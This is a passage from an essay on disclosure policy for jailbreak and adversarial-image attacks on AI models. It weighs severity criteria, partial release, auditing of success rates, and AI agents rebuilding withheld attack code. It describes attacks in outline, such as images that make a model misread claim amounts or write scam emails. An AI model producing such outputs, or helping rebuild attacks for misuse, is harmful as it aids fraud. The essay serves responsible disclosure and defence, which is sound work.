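| Further consequences | Some companies may stay exposed for years | Most of the exposure ends with a good fix |

For the open model, the researcher could tell the main hosting companies and soon afterward issue a public warning that names the model and advises employers to have a person check large claims. The researcher could also give the code to companies that want to test their own systems, without posting it online. For the closed model, it would make more sense to report the attack to the developer and wait to publish the method until a fix stops new images as well as the reported ones. Publishing it then would help other developers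 and give fraudsters much less to use.

Severity is harder to judge than it appears in the table. The same alteration might make a hospital's model read a 20-milligram dose as 200 milligrams. MLCommons judges severity by the worst realistic harm, so a researcher who followed it would have to consider hospitals even if every experiment used receipts. If the attack worked on medical documents, there would be a strong case for withholding the code from everyone except developers and the organisations at risk.

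The five criteria work less well for a jailbreak of an open model, because they describe how dangerous a weakness is but leave out what else an attacker could use. Suppose an altered picture gets the model to write scam emails. Two of the criteria count against publishing the attack, because nobody can fix every copy of the model and the picture may also work on closely related models. But a scammer who can run an uncensored copy gains almost nothing from the picture.

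Maple and colleagues partly make up for this by separately asking whether a release makes a weakness materially easier to exploit. A researcher could apply that test before the five criteria. If the answer is clearly no, the inability to fix old copies matters much less. The criteria also have no scores or order of priority, so people who agree about all five could still disagree about what to publish.

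### What partial release costs

When researchers withhold prompts and answers, other people can't check whether the attack worked. This is a serious problem because the number of tries, the choice of judge and the definition of success can all change the reported result. Mukhopadhyay acknowledges that withholding most of the images makes it harder for independent researchers to reproduce the results or audit the scoring, and plans to give vetted safety researchers the full dataset under an agreement about its use.

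Maple and colleagues suggest several ways to check findings without publishing them in full, including confidential appendices, secure stores of evidence and third-party verification. Time-stamped submissions could also let researchers prove they found something first, which removes one reason to rush to publish. So far, an MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the benchmark's attack code, which is useful but less independent than an outside review.

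An auditor can check a reported success rate without reading every transcript. Suppose researchers report an 80% success rate and let an auditor judge 50 randomly chosen transcripts. If the claim is right, the auditor should usually find between 34 and 46 successes. Finding only 30 would be a clear warning. A sample this small can't distinguish 80% from 75%, but it can catch an exaggeration large enough to mislead a developer or a customer. Each auditor is another person who could leak the material, so it makes sense for a few trusted auditors to check many papers.

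Researchers may withhold results that are unreliable, as well as those that could be misused. MLCommons published no breakdown of each model's results by type of harm, because its automated judge still made too many errors and there were only 24 original prompts for each type. If a model gave unsafe answers to 3 of 24 independent prompts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, so a company could lose customers over a difference that was due to chance.

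That caution also keeps useful information from defenders. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it. Maple and colleagues now expect to publish them in a future version, with margins of error. These results are success rates, so publishing them wouldn't show anyone how to carry out an attack.

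Success rates can still help attackers choose what to try. Players of Tensor Trust were far more likely to reuse an attack that had just worked on them than one that had failed. Readers of a paper that withholds its prompts but reports 90% success for a particular method similarly learn that the method is worth rebuilding. Pooling results for a broad category of attacks reveals less, as long as the category contains enough different methods.

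### Withholding code when AI agents can rebuild it

A common compromise is to publish the method but withhold the code. This protects people only if the code is hard to recreate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents rebuilt 30 published text attacks, taking about half an hour each on average, and that they rebuilt eight of these from the paper's text alone.

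Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would misuse an attack if they had working code. Only 5 of them could write it themselves from the paper, but 70 could get an AI agent to do it. Withholding the code would have stopped 95 people before such agents existed, but would stop only 30 now. Those 30 might lack access to a capable agent, or their agent might refuse to help. Publishing the method but withholding the code still has some value, but much less than it had. The same is true of older papers whose authors withheld code when rebuilding it was harder, since the published methods can't be taken back.

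Agents also make it easier for honest researchers to check a paper without its code, so withholding code now does less harm to science. But agents probably weaken the protection that withholding code provides more than they reduce this harm. An attacker can use any version that works, even if it differs from the original, while a researcher checking a published success rate needs a faithful copy, because a small change in the wording or the number of tries could explain a different result.

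Trained models and adversarial images can be harder to rebuild than code. Cui, Pang and colleagues needed data and computing power as well as a method to train their attacker model, and an adversarial image may take many hours to compute even for someone who has the program. The experiments with agents covered only text attacks, so they don't show how well agents would rebuild an attack that depends on images or sound. It would be risky to assume that agents couldn't, since those attacks are also mostly software.

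For a severe attack that nobody has fixed, the important decision is how much of the method to describe. The method is harder to withhold than the code, because it is usually what makes the paper worth publishing. Researchers who find such an attack on a closed model can delay the paper until the developer has a fix. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they can report which model is affected and how often the attack works, and give the method only to developers and auditors.

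Researchers have little reason to withhold even the code for an ordinary jailbreak of an open model, unless it also works on stronger closed models. Misusers can already remove the open model's safeguards, and without the code other researchers would lose the easiest way to check the result.
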